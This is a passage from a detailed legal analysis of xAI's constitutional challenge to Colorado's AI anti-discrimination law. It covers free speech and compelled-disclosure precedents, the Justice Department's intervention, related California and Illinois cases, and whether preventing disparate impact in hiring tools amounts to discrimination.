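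*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) comes closer, because it concerned choices that companies carry out through software. Florida and Texas had limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The Court said that a platform makes expressive choices when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own standards, and that a state may not override those choices to achieve "its own conception of speech nirvana". xAI argues that a company does the same thing when it trains a model under its own standards. The Court did not go that far. It did not address feeds that respond only to users' behavior, and it sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the two laws covered.

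In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that Colorado could not use its ban on discrimination by businesses to make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples when she objected to the message. The case is xAI's best precedent for arguing that an anti-discrimination law can violate the First Amendment. But Colorado had agreed that the designer's sites were expressive and would convey her own message, and the Court acknowledged that anti-discrimination laws apply to a vast number of goods and services that express nothing. To benefit from the ruling, xAI has to show that Grok's output is comparable to the designer's sites when Grok does the work that Colorado regulated.

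### A political question and a job applicant

Suppose a user in Denver asks Grok whether any country has reduced murders by banning handguns. xAI reports that when a research group asked the major chatbots a similar question in December 2025, most said yes, while Grok and one other disagreed. If Colorado had fined xAI for Grok's answer, xAI would have had a very strong First Amendment case, because it had published instructions on how Grok should handle political controversies and the state would have been punishing one side of a debate.

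The 2024 law's duty of care did not cover an answer about gun policy, because such an answer does not decide a particular person's job, loan or treatment. xAI's claim depends on a side effect. The same model produces both political answers and hiring scores, so retraining it for hiring might change its political answers. That could happen, and if it did, Colorado would have burdened political speech without meaning to. But xAI does not identify any political answer that would have changed. It tells the court that the details of how Grok works "are irrelevant to this lawsuit", although they would show whether a fix for hiring could leave political answers unchanged.

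Now suppose the Denver retailer uses Grok to score résumés, and Grok gives a woman a 62, below the cutoff, because she spent three years at home with her children. The law did cover this use. Colorado could reply to xAI that the law regulated decisions about who gets an interview, and that any effect on Grok's words was incidental.

The reply rests on long-established free speech law. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court explained that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only" because the law is aimed at the hiring. Under *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), which involved a man who burned his draft card in protest, a law aimed at conduct may incidentally burden speech if the state shows that the law serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and burdens speech no more than that interest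 requires. This test is a form of intermediate scrutiny, and states often pass it.

xAI can answer that it would not have rejected the applicant. The retailer would have done that, and xAI would have supplied only words and a number. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court refused to treat a burden on speech as incidental where the law applied to people because of what they communicated. The employment tests in *Griggs* also consisted of words, but there the employer had to justify using them, and the companies that wrote the tests faced no claim.

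*Pittsburgh Press v. Human Relations Commission* (1973) helps Colorado with this difficulty, and xAI does not discuss the case in Count I. A newspaper printed job advertisements in separate columns for men and women and defended the layout as an editorial judgment. The newspaper was not the employer either, but the Court still upheld an order to stop the practice because the columns helped employers discriminate illegally. However, anyone reading those columns could see the discrimination, while Grok's 62 might contribute to it without anyone noticing.

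Federal law already imposes a duty of care on some private assessments of individuals. Credit bureaus, for example, have long had to follow reasonable procedures to keep their reports accurate. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), the Court also gave a false credit report less protection than public debate receives, partly because the report concerned a private matter and went to only five subscribers. Colorado's duty, however, concerned unlawful differences between groups, and xAI contends that avoiding those differences can conflict with accuracy.

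Colorado has the better argument about the job applicant. xAI has never heard of the woman and has no message about her, and the retailer wants the score only to make a hiring decision, which anti-discrimination law already regulates. The recruiter could still have asked Grok whether employment gaps predict poor performance and probably received the same answer as anyone else, because the law's broad example of a substantial factor covered only content "concerning a consumer". xAI's argument would be stronger if the only effective way to correct the score also changed that general answer.

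The legislature had tried to avoid such conflicts by including a clause that protects First Amendment rights. xAI does not mention this clause in either of its speech counts. The clause might have encouraged a judge to read the law narrowly, but it could not have done much more, because a company cannot tell from it which duties a court would later excuse.

### Whether a chatbot's answers are speech

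xAI also makes a claim on behalf of Grok's users, which does not require Grok to have rights or xAI to have intended any message. The First Amendment protects people's right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a rule under which the post office held back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it. The foreign senders had no First Amendment rights, but the Americans who might want to read the material did. xAI argues by analogy that Grok's users have a right to its answers, and it warns that they would receive only "government-approved, sanitized versions". The argument works well for the person asking about handguns. The retailer's interest in the 62 is mostly an interest in a hiring tool.

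One federal judge has considered both ideas. A mother sued Character Technologies, which runs a chatbot app, after her teenage son died by suicide, and the company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in central Florida declined to dismiss most of the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the free speech group FIRE, quotes her as saying she was "not prepared to hold that [LLM] output is speech" and calls her analysis cursory.

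According to *The Listener's First Amendment*, a law review article, Conway let the company assert its users' rights but found that it had not explained why a language model's words are speech. The article stresses that she was ruling on an early motion and left the matter open. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision. The decision gives Colorado some support against the claim xAI makes on its users' behalf, but no holding to rely on.

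The mother had argued that output is speech only if it reflects a human being's intent to express something. She cited an older appeals court decision about Blackie, a talking cat, whose owners could not claim free speech rights on his behalf, as the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* recounts. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a more serious version of the point in her separate opinion in *Moody*. If a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the tool decides which ones qualify, she asked, "has a human being with First Amendment rights made an inherently expressive choice?" Conway drew on that opinion, according to the website *Is AI Chatbot Output Protected Speech Under the First Amendment?*

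The Center for Democracy and Technology and EFF, a digital rights group, took the other side in a brief in *Garcia*. They described the human choices that shape a model's output, from the training data to the system prompt. During reinforcement learning, for example, a company can tell its human raters to reward answers that match the scientific consensus on climate change, or answers that deny it. The user's instructions also shape the output. xAI gives essentially the same account of how it builds Grok.

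Each account can be right about some outputs. xAI wrote instructions about political controversy, and Grok's answer on handguns may well follow from them. But Grok could rate parents as worse employees without anyone at xAI having decided that raising children makes them so. xAI could say that leaving Grok's judgments alone is part of its truth-seeking philosophy, but then a developer could make any flaw protected speech by choosing not to fix it.

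xAI's lawsuits may produce more rulings. But a Minnesota judge denied the company an injunction against a ban on "nudification" tools, mainly because it had sued late and shown no irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

### Making a company report on bias

In Count II, xAI objects to the disclosures the law would have required, which are the customer documents, the website summary and the 90-day notices of discrimination. This claim would survive even if a court decided that Grok's answers are not speech, because the disclosures would have been xAI's own words. The First Amendment protects a right to stay silent, including about facts.

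*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains the three tests courts use for laws like this. Courts start with strict scrutiny because a state that orders someone to say something dictates the content of that speech. Commercial speech gets intermediate scrutiny under *Central Hudson v. Public Service Commission* (1980), which requires that the rule directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. The test that is easiest for a state to meet comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), which lets a state require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome.

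The lawyer in *Zauderer* had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. Ohio could discipline him for failing to add that they might still owe court costs. Most disclosure laws survive the *Zauderer* test, so companies try hard to avoid it. xAI says the test covers only misleading advertisements, which Sokhansanj and Arnold call a minority position. It also argues that its statements about bias would not be commercial speech, would require judgment as well as facts, and would concern one of the country's most divisive subjects. As evidence that the subject is controversial, it cites the lack of agreement on how to measure fairness and the pending discrimination lawsuits.

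xAI treats the disclosures as one package, but they differ a good deal. A summary of the training data, a list of known limitations and instructions for use are mostly facts about a product, and xAI would have given them to the businesses buying or using it. Even an account of bias testing can be factual. A developer that reports which tests it ran takes no position on whether they were the best ones. Predicting "reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination" calls for more judgment. The 90-day notice goes further still, because a company would have to apply Colorado's definition to its own product and perhaps admit that it had helped someone break the law.

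xAI also says that the disclosures would not refer to a particular product. That may be true of the website summary, which covered types of systems, but it is wrong about the customer documents, which described a specific high-risk system. Courts treat a reference to a specific product as one sign of commercial speech.

xAI suggests that Colorado could test AI models itself and publish the results. It adds that researchers and AI companies already publish "functionally identical information". Its examples do not bear this out. One is Anthropic's study of Claude 2, which would tell the Denver retailer nothing about Grok, and another is xAI's own testing for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The state could test the public chatbot, but it would have a harder time testing a version that a hospital had set up with its own instructions and records.

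### The Colorado social media case

xAI's best recent precedent comes from the court where it sued. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Judge William Martínez blocked another Colorado law at the request of NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies. That law required social media platforms to give users under 18 information on how social media affects the developing brain and their health. A platform could design its own method or use a notice that appeared after an hour's use in a day, or between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and returned at least every 30 minutes.

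Martínez rejected Weiser's defense of the notices under *Zauderer*. He reasoned that the notices were not advertisements and did not refer to a particular product, and that platforms had no economic reason to discourage their own users. He concluded that Colorado was making companies give opinions on a matter of social and scientific concern, so he applied strict scrutiny. He accepted that the state had a compelling interest in informing children, but found that NetChoice would probably win because Colorado could have delivered the message itself or offered companies incentives to do so.

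xAI borrows this reasoning closely, including the idea that the state should do its own speaking. The two sets of disclosures have different audiences, though. The social media notices interrupted teenagers to warn them about a habit, while much of the AI paperwork would have gone to a business that needed to know how its software worked. Martínez also relied on *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), which is closer to xAI's situation. In that case, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, the Ninth Circuit, blocked a requirement that online businesses report on the risks their services posed to children and plan how to reduce them. Colorado's risk statements would have asked for a similar kind of judgment, although the California reports concerned harmful content, which made censorship a more obvious danger.

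Another part of the ruling could hurt xAI on Count I. NetChoice had asked Martínez to consider how the law applied to its own members, but the law had not yet taken effect, so he had no concrete case to examine and asked instead whether it was invalid on its face. To win that kind of claim under *Moody*, a challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. NetChoice could do so because every platform had to deliver much the same message. xAI asked for an order protecting only itself, but the law it was challenging had not taken effect either. A judge who treated its challenge the same way would have to consider the credit models and résumé scorers that the law also covered, many of which are never used to discuss politics.

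Martínez's order does not bind other judges, even in the same court. Weiser appealed, arguing that the notices fit a long tradition of rules that keep commercial speech accurate, according to MediaPost's *Colorado Urges Court To Reinstate Social Media Warnings*. He dropped the appeal on December 2, 2026, according to *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2026), a case summary from the Washington Legal Foundation, which had filed a brief against the law. As a result, the appeals court, whose rulings bind Colorado's federal judges, will not review the order, and xAI can keep citing it.

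### The California training-data case

xAI had less success in California. It sued that state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, over a law known as AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary has to cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, roughly how much there is, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal information. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues.

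Bernal found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, even though they do not advertise anything, because they help people choose between AI models (extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy, *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026). Before relying on a model, for example, a customer might want to know whether it was trained on medical data. Bernal's definition of commercial speech is broader than Martínez's. If a Colorado judge adopted it, the documents for business customers would probably count as commercial speech.

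Bernal thought the summaries might be factual and uncontroversial, but he hesitated to use *Zauderer* in a case so far removed from misleading advertisements, so he applied *Central Hudson* instead. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. He wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" once the parties had developed the evidence on whether California was demanding more than it needed, but that was not enough for a preliminary injunction.

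xAI had also called the California law vague because the legislature did not define "dataset". Bernal observed that xAI used the word with ease in its own complaint. A Colorado judge could make a similar remark about xAI's use of "high-risk".

The ruling is less helpful to Colorado on bias. xAI had told Bernal that California's real aim was to root out biased data and influence what models say. He rejected this because the language about bias came from a labor group that supported the bill, and nothing in the law itself suggested a plan to steer models' output. Colorado's statute, by contrast, focused on discrimination and required developers to describe what they had done about it. Sokhansanj and Arnold conclude that laws requiring facts, such as the sources of training data, are easier to defend than laws requiring judgments, such as assessments of possible bias.

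Colorado's law is less vulnerable than California's to a trade-secret challenge. xAI argues that California is taking its property by making it reveal how it trains Grok. It could not easily argue this against Colorado's law, which let developers leave trade secrets out. xAI's rivals do not seem to have found California's requirements ruinous. OpenAI and Anthropic had posted their training-data summaries by January 2026 (Sokhansanj 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*), and both kept them general.

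xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard arguments on November 18, 2026. xAI wants strict scrutiny and says that even a partial account of its sources could tip off competitors, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* California replies that the summaries are factual product disclosures and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief in which the institute, a free speech center at Columbia University, supports a relaxed test for accurate information about commercial products. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

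The Ninth Circuit had not ruled as of November 28, Popular AI reported. Bernal has paused the case in his court until it does, and developers still have to publish their summaries in the meantime. The appeal concerns only whether xAI should get temporary relief, and the decision will not bind a judge in Colorado. But it could show whether appeals judges consider facts about an AI model to be ordinary product information. Colorado would need to establish that before it could defend the more disputed disclosures about discrimination.

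## How did the Justice Department become a party?

Count VI, about six pages of the 75-page complaint, was the claim that allowed the federal government to join the case. In it, xAI challenges the diversity exemption under the Equal Protection Clause. A section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, now 42 U.S.C. § 2000h-2, allows the United States to join an existing lawsuit over a denial of equal protection.

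### A right dating from 1964

An outsider that wants to join a federal lawsuit usually has to show that it has an interest at stake that the existing parties may not protect, or ask the judge to use discretion to let it in. The judge has no such discretion if Congress has given the outsider an unconditional right to intervene.

The statute, quoted in full in *Section 902 of Title IX of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* (2008), gives the United States that right on four conditions. Someone must already have sued in federal court. The suit must seek relief from a denial of equal protection "on account of race, color, religion, sex or national origin". The attorney general must certify that the case is of general public importance, and must apply in time. The United States can then obtain the same relief as if it had brought the case itself.

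Count VI met the second condition because xAI alleges that the exemption lets companies balance their systems' results by race. The statute covers any suit "seeking relief" of this kind, so the claim did not have to be strong.

xAI's other five counts would not have been enough. They concern speech, interstate commerce and vagueness, and a state can violate those parts of the Constitution while treating every race and sex alike. Even an equal protection claim would have failed the test if it had concerned only age or veteran status, which Colorado's law protected but § 2000h-2 does not list.

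Without Count VI, the department could still have filed a supporting brief or asked the judge to use his discretion to let it join the case. It could also have sued Colorado itself, but its authority to do so would have been doubtful. In *United States v. Solomon* (1977), a federal appeals court did not let the department sue Maryland officials over the treatment of residents at a state institution, because no statute authorized the suit. Section 2000h-2 only lets the department join a suit that someone else has filed, so the department needed a plaintiff with an equal protection claim to use it against Colorado. xAI was the first to bring one.

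### One day on the docket

The case first went to Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung, who could decide it only if every party agreed. Not all of them did, and on April 14 the court randomly reassigned it to Chief Judge Daniel Domenico, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*.

On Friday, April 24, the department filed an unopposed motion to intervene. It attached a certificate from Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche that the case was of general public importance, and a complaint in intervention, the pleading in which an outsider joining a lawsuit states its own claims. A lawyer for Weiser formally entered the case the same day.

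Domenico granted the motion that day in a one-paragraph order. He reasoned that the Civil Rights Act gives the United States an unconditional right to intervene in equal protection cases that the attorney general certifies. xAI had brought an equal protection claim, and Blanche had certified the case. The motion was also timely, because the department had filed it fifteen days after xAI sued and almost two months before the first scheduling conference. Domenico told the clerk to add the United States to the case's title and to file its complaint as a separate entry.

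The order did not address the merits of the equal protection claim. Domenico also did not consider whether the case was important, because the statute leaves that to the attorney general. Weiser did not oppose the motion, and he would probably have lost if he had. In *Spangler v. United States* (1969), the Ninth Circuit had called the department's right under this statute "absolute" once it meets the conditions.

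Three pages on AI Law Wiki describe the filing incorrectly. *XAI Corp v Weiser* lists the department as having "intervened as amicus". An amicus, or friend of the court, files a brief in a case without becoming a party to it. *News DOJ Joins xAI Colorado AI Law Challenge 2026* calls the filing a statement of interest, a similar document that the department can submit in any court. *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* gives May 5 as the date the department became a party. The docket contains no amicus brief or statement of interest from the department. It shows the complaint entered on April 24 and no filings by anyone in May.

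### What a party can do

A party can bring its own claims, demand evidence from the other side, ask for an injunction and appeal if it loses, while an amicus can only try to persuade the judge. xAI and Weiser could settle their own dispute, but not the department's claims without its agreement. The department also joined the request to pause enforcement, which the court granted on April 27.

A party can sometimes keep a case going after the original plaintiff has gone. In *Pasadena City Board of Education v. Spangler* (1976), students and their parents had sued to desegregate a California school district, and the United States had intervened under § 2000h-2. Years later the district asked to change the desegregation order. By the time the dispute reached the Supreme Court, all the original students had graduated, and nobody had made the suit a class action on behalf of other students. The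 Court found that the case would have been moot, with no live dispute left to decide, if the United States had not still been a party.

Pasadena is the kind of case Congress had in mind in 1964, when Black families were suing segregated school systems, often with fewer resources than the officials they sued. But the statute does not require the government to take a particular side in a dispute about race. The Trump administration has used it against state laws meant to promote diversity, first in Illinois and then in Colorado.

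### The Illinois precedent

Under the Illinois law, nonprofits that report giving at least $1 million in grants to other charities must publish the combined demographics of their directors and officers, including race and gender. Individuals may decline to answer. The American Alliance for Equal Rights, a group founded by the anti-affirmative-action activist Edward Blum, sued in January 2025 on behalf of two unnamed members. It argued that the law violated free speech by forcing nonprofits to discuss these subjects, and violated equal protection by pressing them to choose board members by race.

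The department moved to join on March 4, 2025, again without opposition. Attorney General Pam Bondi said the United States would not "sit idly while a state denies its citizens equal protection", according to Capitol Fax's *USDOJ wants to join challenge to Illinois law* (2025). Once admitted, the department added the state and Governor JB Pritzker, whom the alliance had not sued, as defendants and filed its own request for a preliminary injunction, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Alliance For Equal Rights v. Bennett*.

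In that request, *Memorandum of Law in Support of United States’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), the Justice Department argued that a state may not induce private organizations to discriminate in ways the state itself could not. Its evidence included a sponsor's statement that the goal was to "nudge" nonprofits to diversify their boards. The department makes a related argument about pressure on companies in Colorado.

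The Illinois case also shows that a right to intervene does not guarantee a hearing on the merits. Illinois did not oppose the department's entry but later asked Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman to dismiss the department's complaint for lack of standing. She did so on August 20, 2025, in the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. Under *Town of Chester v. Laroe Estates* (2017), an intervenor that seeks relief beyond what the original plaintiff seeks must show an injury of its own. The department sought an order against two additional defendants, and Coleman found that it had suffered no injury. In her view, Congress could authorize the department to intervene but could not waive the constitutional requirement of an injury.

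Coleman also dismissed the alliance's own equal protection claim. She thought it speculative that the two members would have to publish anything, because their directors might all decline to answer.

The department appealed. Its *Brief for the United States as Intervening Plaintiff-Appellant* argued that every violation of federal law injures the United States as a sovereign, and that the government may also sue to protect its citizens' constitutional rights. The brief relied most heavily on *Pasadena*, which the Supreme Court could not have decided unless the United States had standing, because no other plaintiff was left.

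That is a good argument, although the Court in *Pasadena* discussed only mootness and never mentioned standing. The department's broader theory is also easier to accept when Congress has authorized the suit, as it did here, than when the government claims a general power to sue over any constitutional violation.

On November 18, 2026, a unanimous panel of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, overturned Coleman's decision and revived the challenge (Miller, *Appeals court revives Trump challenge to Illinois’ nonprofit diversity disclosure law*, 2026). Her ruling is therefore little help to Weiser, although the Seventh Circuit's decisions do not bind judges in Colorado.

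He could still raise the same objection, because Domenico decided only that the department could join. The Tenth Circuit, whose rulings do bind Colorado's federal judges, let the United States sue in *United States v. Colorado Supreme Court* (1996), but the state ethics rules in that case interfered with the work of federal prosecutors. Colorado's AI law regulated private companies, so the department would probably have to rely on *Pasadena* and its own interest in enforcing the Constitution.

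### What the department asked for, and what it left out

The department asked the court to declare the 2024 law unconstitutional and to stop Weiser from enforcing it. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, a law firm's summary, describes two equal protection claims. The first is that the law pushed companies to discriminate to even out results between groups, and the second is that its diversity exemption authorized discrimination.

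The second claim closely follows xAI's Count VI. The first is broader because it challenges the law's main duty and would still matter if a court struck out the exemption.

The department's complaint also covers companies that xAI's does not. It alleges that the law "coerces deployers to engage in demographic-conscious use of AI", which would include the Denver retailer screening job applicants. An order protecting only xAI would not help a retailer that used another company's software. Under *Town of Chester*, the department can rely on xAI's standing if it asks only for what xAI wants, but it would need its own standing to seek a broader order that protects such a retailer.

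Neither the department nor xAI claimed preemption, which means that a valid federal law displaces state law. AI Law Wiki is mistaken on this point too. Congress had not passed a law that would have supported such a claim against Colorado's.

The department also left the free speech claims to xAI, although its complaint mentions speech. In Illinois, too, the alliance brought a First Amendment claim and the department did not. This fits § 2000h-2, which authorizes the department to join a case about equal protection but does not mention speech. A separate First Amendment claim would have invited the objection that succeeded in *Solomon*, that Congress had not authorized the government to sue. But if its equal protection claims fail, the department has no other claims, whereas xAI has five other counts.

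### Politics and a quiet defendant

The department gave broader reasons in its April 24 press release (Justice Department, 2026). Harmeet Dhillon, the head of its Civil Rights Division, called it illegal to make AI companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" (DEI is diversity, equity and inclusion). Brett Shumate, the head of the Civil Division, argued that laws forcing models "to produce false results or promote ideological bias" threatened national and economic security. He also tied American success in AI to removing barriers to innovation.

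Only part of this matches the legal case. A law can slow AI companies, or even make their products less accurate, without denying anyone equal protection. The press release also describes the exemption as a "carveout for discriminatory algorithms" designed to advance diversity, but doesn't mention that the exemption covered only expanding a pool.

The Justice Department's intervention was its first in a challenge to a state's AI regulations, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*. President Trump had ordered the department in December to set up a task force to challenge such laws. David Sacks, who was advising Trump on AI, posted that models should not have to "alter truthful output to comply with DEI".

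Weiser's office declined to comment to Axios and also to Bloomberg, as Mekelburg reported in *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law*. It has not set out a defense in court either. Weiser's answer to xAI was due on June 12, but the April 27 order suspended the deadlines in the case, and as of mid-November he had not answered either complaint.

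## Does preventing unequal outcomes force companies to discriminate?

Nobody has yet defended the 2024 law in court against the equal protection claims. The Fourteenth Amendment bars a state from denying anyone "the equal protection of the laws", but Colorado's law set no quota and named no race to favor. The Justice Department and xAI therefore have to show that the law forced or permitted private companies to discriminate.

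### What the department and xAI allege

The Justice Department objects to the law's duty of care itself. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, a law firm's client alert (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), reports that the department argues Colorado imposed liability for disparate impact and that this "effectively requires developers and deployers to discriminate" by race, sex, religion and other protected traits.

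The argument has four steps. First, Colorado penalized unequal effects. Second, a company could avoid the penalty only by changing its model's outputs until the groups' results came closer together. Third, changing outputs for that reason is discrimination. Fourth, a state may not make a company do what the state could not do itself. The first three steps are open to dispute, but the Supreme Court accepted the fourth in *Norwood v. Harrison* (1973), when it stopped Mississippi from lending textbooks to segregated private schools.

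xAI makes a milder version of the argument in its claim about interstate commerce, where xAI warns that developers "may incidentally overcorrect" and so cause the discrimination that Colorado wanted to prevent. A law that might lead some companies to overcorrect is a long way from one that compels all of them to discriminate.

The Justice Department claims that the law's diversity exemption authorizes intentional discrimination. Its complaint gives the example of a hiring tool that disadvantages white applicants. To win on this claim, the department has to show that the exemption would have covered such a tool and that Colorado would have been responsible for a private company's use of it.

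xAI's Count VI also centers on the exemption, but presents it as a choice forced on developers. xAI could keep Grok "maximally truth-seeking", pay for compliance and risk penalties for "any disparate impact". Or it could build an AI system solely to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination, and be safe. In xAI's view, a state that rewards companies according to how they treat race has to pass strict scrutiny. Colorado would fail, because the legislature made no findings, identified no past discrimination to remedy and set no point at which the preferences would end.

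### Six hundred applicants

Whether reducing a disparity counts as discrimination depends on how a company does it. Suppose 600 people apply to the Denver retailer, 400 from racial group A and 200 from racial group B. Its screening tool passes 200 people from group A (50 percent) and 60 from group B (30 percent), so group B's pass rate is 0.6 times group A's.

Federal agencies have long used a four-fifths rule to judge such gaps. They generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80 percent of the highest group's rate. This is only a rule of thumb. An employer below 80 percent can still win by showing that its test measures what the job requires, and an employer above it can lose. Courts also ask whether chance could explain the gap. Here it almost certainly could not, because the difference is more than four and a half standard deviations, and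 courts usually begin to treat a gap as meaningful at about two.

Now suppose the software company finds that the tool gives weight to applicants' ZIP codes. These have nothing to do with job performance, but the two groups tend to live in different parts of the city. The company could remove ZIP codes from the model, or it could leave the model unchanged and set a lower cut-off score for group B.

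| Version of the tool | Group A passing (of 400) | Group B passing (of 200) | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 (50%) | 60 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Without ZIP codes | 184 (46%) | 76 (38%) | 0.83 |
| Separate cut-offs | 173 (43.3%) | 87 (43.5%) | about 1 |

All three versions pass 260 people, so any gain for group B is a loss for group A. Removing ZIP codes takes 16 places from group A, and using separate cut-offs takes 27. Some people lose places under both remedies, so that fact doesn't distinguish them.

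Removing ZIP codes from a hiring tool and setting separate cut-offs by race differ in how they treat each applicant. Without ZIP codes, everyone faces the same scoring rule and cut-off, and the tool can score a person without knowing her race. The company needs racial data only to test the results. With separate cut-offs, two people who both score 68 can get different answers purely because of race. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, expressly forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by race. A rejected white applicant could sue on the same terms as anyone else, since the Supreme Court held in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that members of majority groups do not face a higher standard of proof.

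Separate cut-offs are therefore plainly race-conscious, while removing ZIP codes is race-conscious only in that the company does it in response to a racial gap. The claim that the law forces companies to discriminate depends largely on whether such a response counts as discrimination.

Colorado's statute did not mention either remedy. Reasonable care would plausibly have required the company to remove the ZIP codes, because it knew they were lowering one group's scores and had no business reason to keep them. That would have left an eight-point gap, a little under two standard deviations. Federal employment law would have allowed that gap if the tool's remaining criteria predicted performance and no equally good alternative produced a smaller one.

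Separate cut-offs, however, would have violated the law that supposedly required them. The Colorado General Assembly defined algorithmic discrimination to include unlawful treatment that disfavors "an individual" because of race, without specifying which race. That definition would have covered the treatment of a member of group A who scored 68 and lost her place because of the two-tier rule. The clause protecting First Amendment rights also ruled out any obligation that "adversely affects the rights or freedoms of a person", which is broad enough to include an applicant's right not to lose a job because of race.

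### The firefighters' exam

The best precedent for treating even the ZIP code remedy as discrimination is the US Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. On the lieutenant exam, 58.1 percent of white candidates passed but only 31.6 percent of Black candidates did, a ratio of 0.54. All ten people in line for immediate promotion to lieutenant were white. The city feared that Black firefighters would sue over the exams' disparate impact, so it threw out the results. White and Hispanic firefighters who had done well then sued the city for disparate treatment.

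The firefighters won five to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that the city had rejected the results because the higher scorers were white, and that good intentions did not change this. An employer may do that only if it has "a strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A statistical gap alone is not enough, because the employer may have a good defense of the test. New Haven had paid a consultant $100,000 to design the exams. The consultant had interviewed officers, ridden along with them and drawn the questions from material the fire department approved. The city had little evidence beyond the results that the exams were flawed.

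So the 0.60 ratio in the hiring example would not have justified throwing out the scores. The irrelevant ZIP codes are a much better reason, since the retailer could not have defended using them.

But timing also matters. Kennedy wrote that Title VII does not prevent an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to design one that offers everyone a fair opportunity. A developer that removes ZIP codes before selling its tool is still designing it, while a retailer that rescores 600 people after seeing who passed is closer to what New Haven did. The city had argued that it could have given the oral exam more weight, which would have made three Black candidates eligible for vacant posts. Kennedy replied that changing the formula could well have violated the ban on altering scores by race. He also found no evidence that the original weights were arbitrary, whereas the developer in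 the example has evidence that using ZIP codes is.

Much of what Colorado required applied at the design stage, such as the developer's account of how it had tested the system before offering it. The retailer's yearly review would have come later, but the retailer could have used it to improve the tool for the next round of applicants without taking anything away from the previous round. A company would have had the most legal trouble if it found unlawful discrimination halfway through a round of hiring. *Ricci* provides a rule for that situation, but the rule is not easy to apply.

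The majority decided the case under Title VII and expressly left the constitutional question open. The department's constitutional argument relies on Justice Antonin Scalia's concurrence, which no other justice joined. Scalia thought that disparate-impact laws "place a racial thumb on the scales" because they make employers look at racial results and act on them. He reasoned that if the government may not discriminate by race, it may not order employers to do so. He thought this applied even though the laws require no quotas, because an employer that designs its hiring practices to reach a racial target still discriminates, "just one step up the chain".

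This reasoning could apply to the ZIP codes, especially if a company tried hundreds of versions of a model and chose the one with the best racial balance. But Scalia left open whether disparate-impact laws are valid, calling the question "not an easy one". He considered the defense that such laws help uncover intentional discrimination that nobody can prove directly. His main doubt was that Title VII might not let an employer escape liability by showing that "its motives were pure and its actions reasonable". Colorado imposed a duty of reasonable care, which a company met if its actions were reasonable, so on this point its law was easier to defend than Title VII.

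Scholars have disagreed about *Ricci* ever since. *The War between Disparate Impact and Equal Protection* (2009), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concluded that the Court had clearly identified the conflict but left it for a future case to resolve. In *The Future of Disparate Impact* (2010), the constitutional scholar Richard Primus proposed a narrower reading, that New Haven went wrong because its remedy hurt particular, visible people who had earned promotions. Nobody loses an earned promotion when a developer removes ZIP codes before anyone has applied. Pauline Kim, an employment law scholar, applied similar thinking to software in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), arguing that designers can take race into account in many ways, only some of which discriminate against white people.

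### Neutral remedies after 2009

The Court returned to disparate impact in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A Texas agency had approved tax credits for 49.7 percent of proposed low-income developments in areas where few white people lived, but for only 37.4 percent in areas that were at least 90 percent white. A nonprofit group argued that this kept Dallas segregated. Kennedy, again writing for five justices, held that the Fair Housing Act covers practices with a disparate impact, even if no one intended to discriminate.

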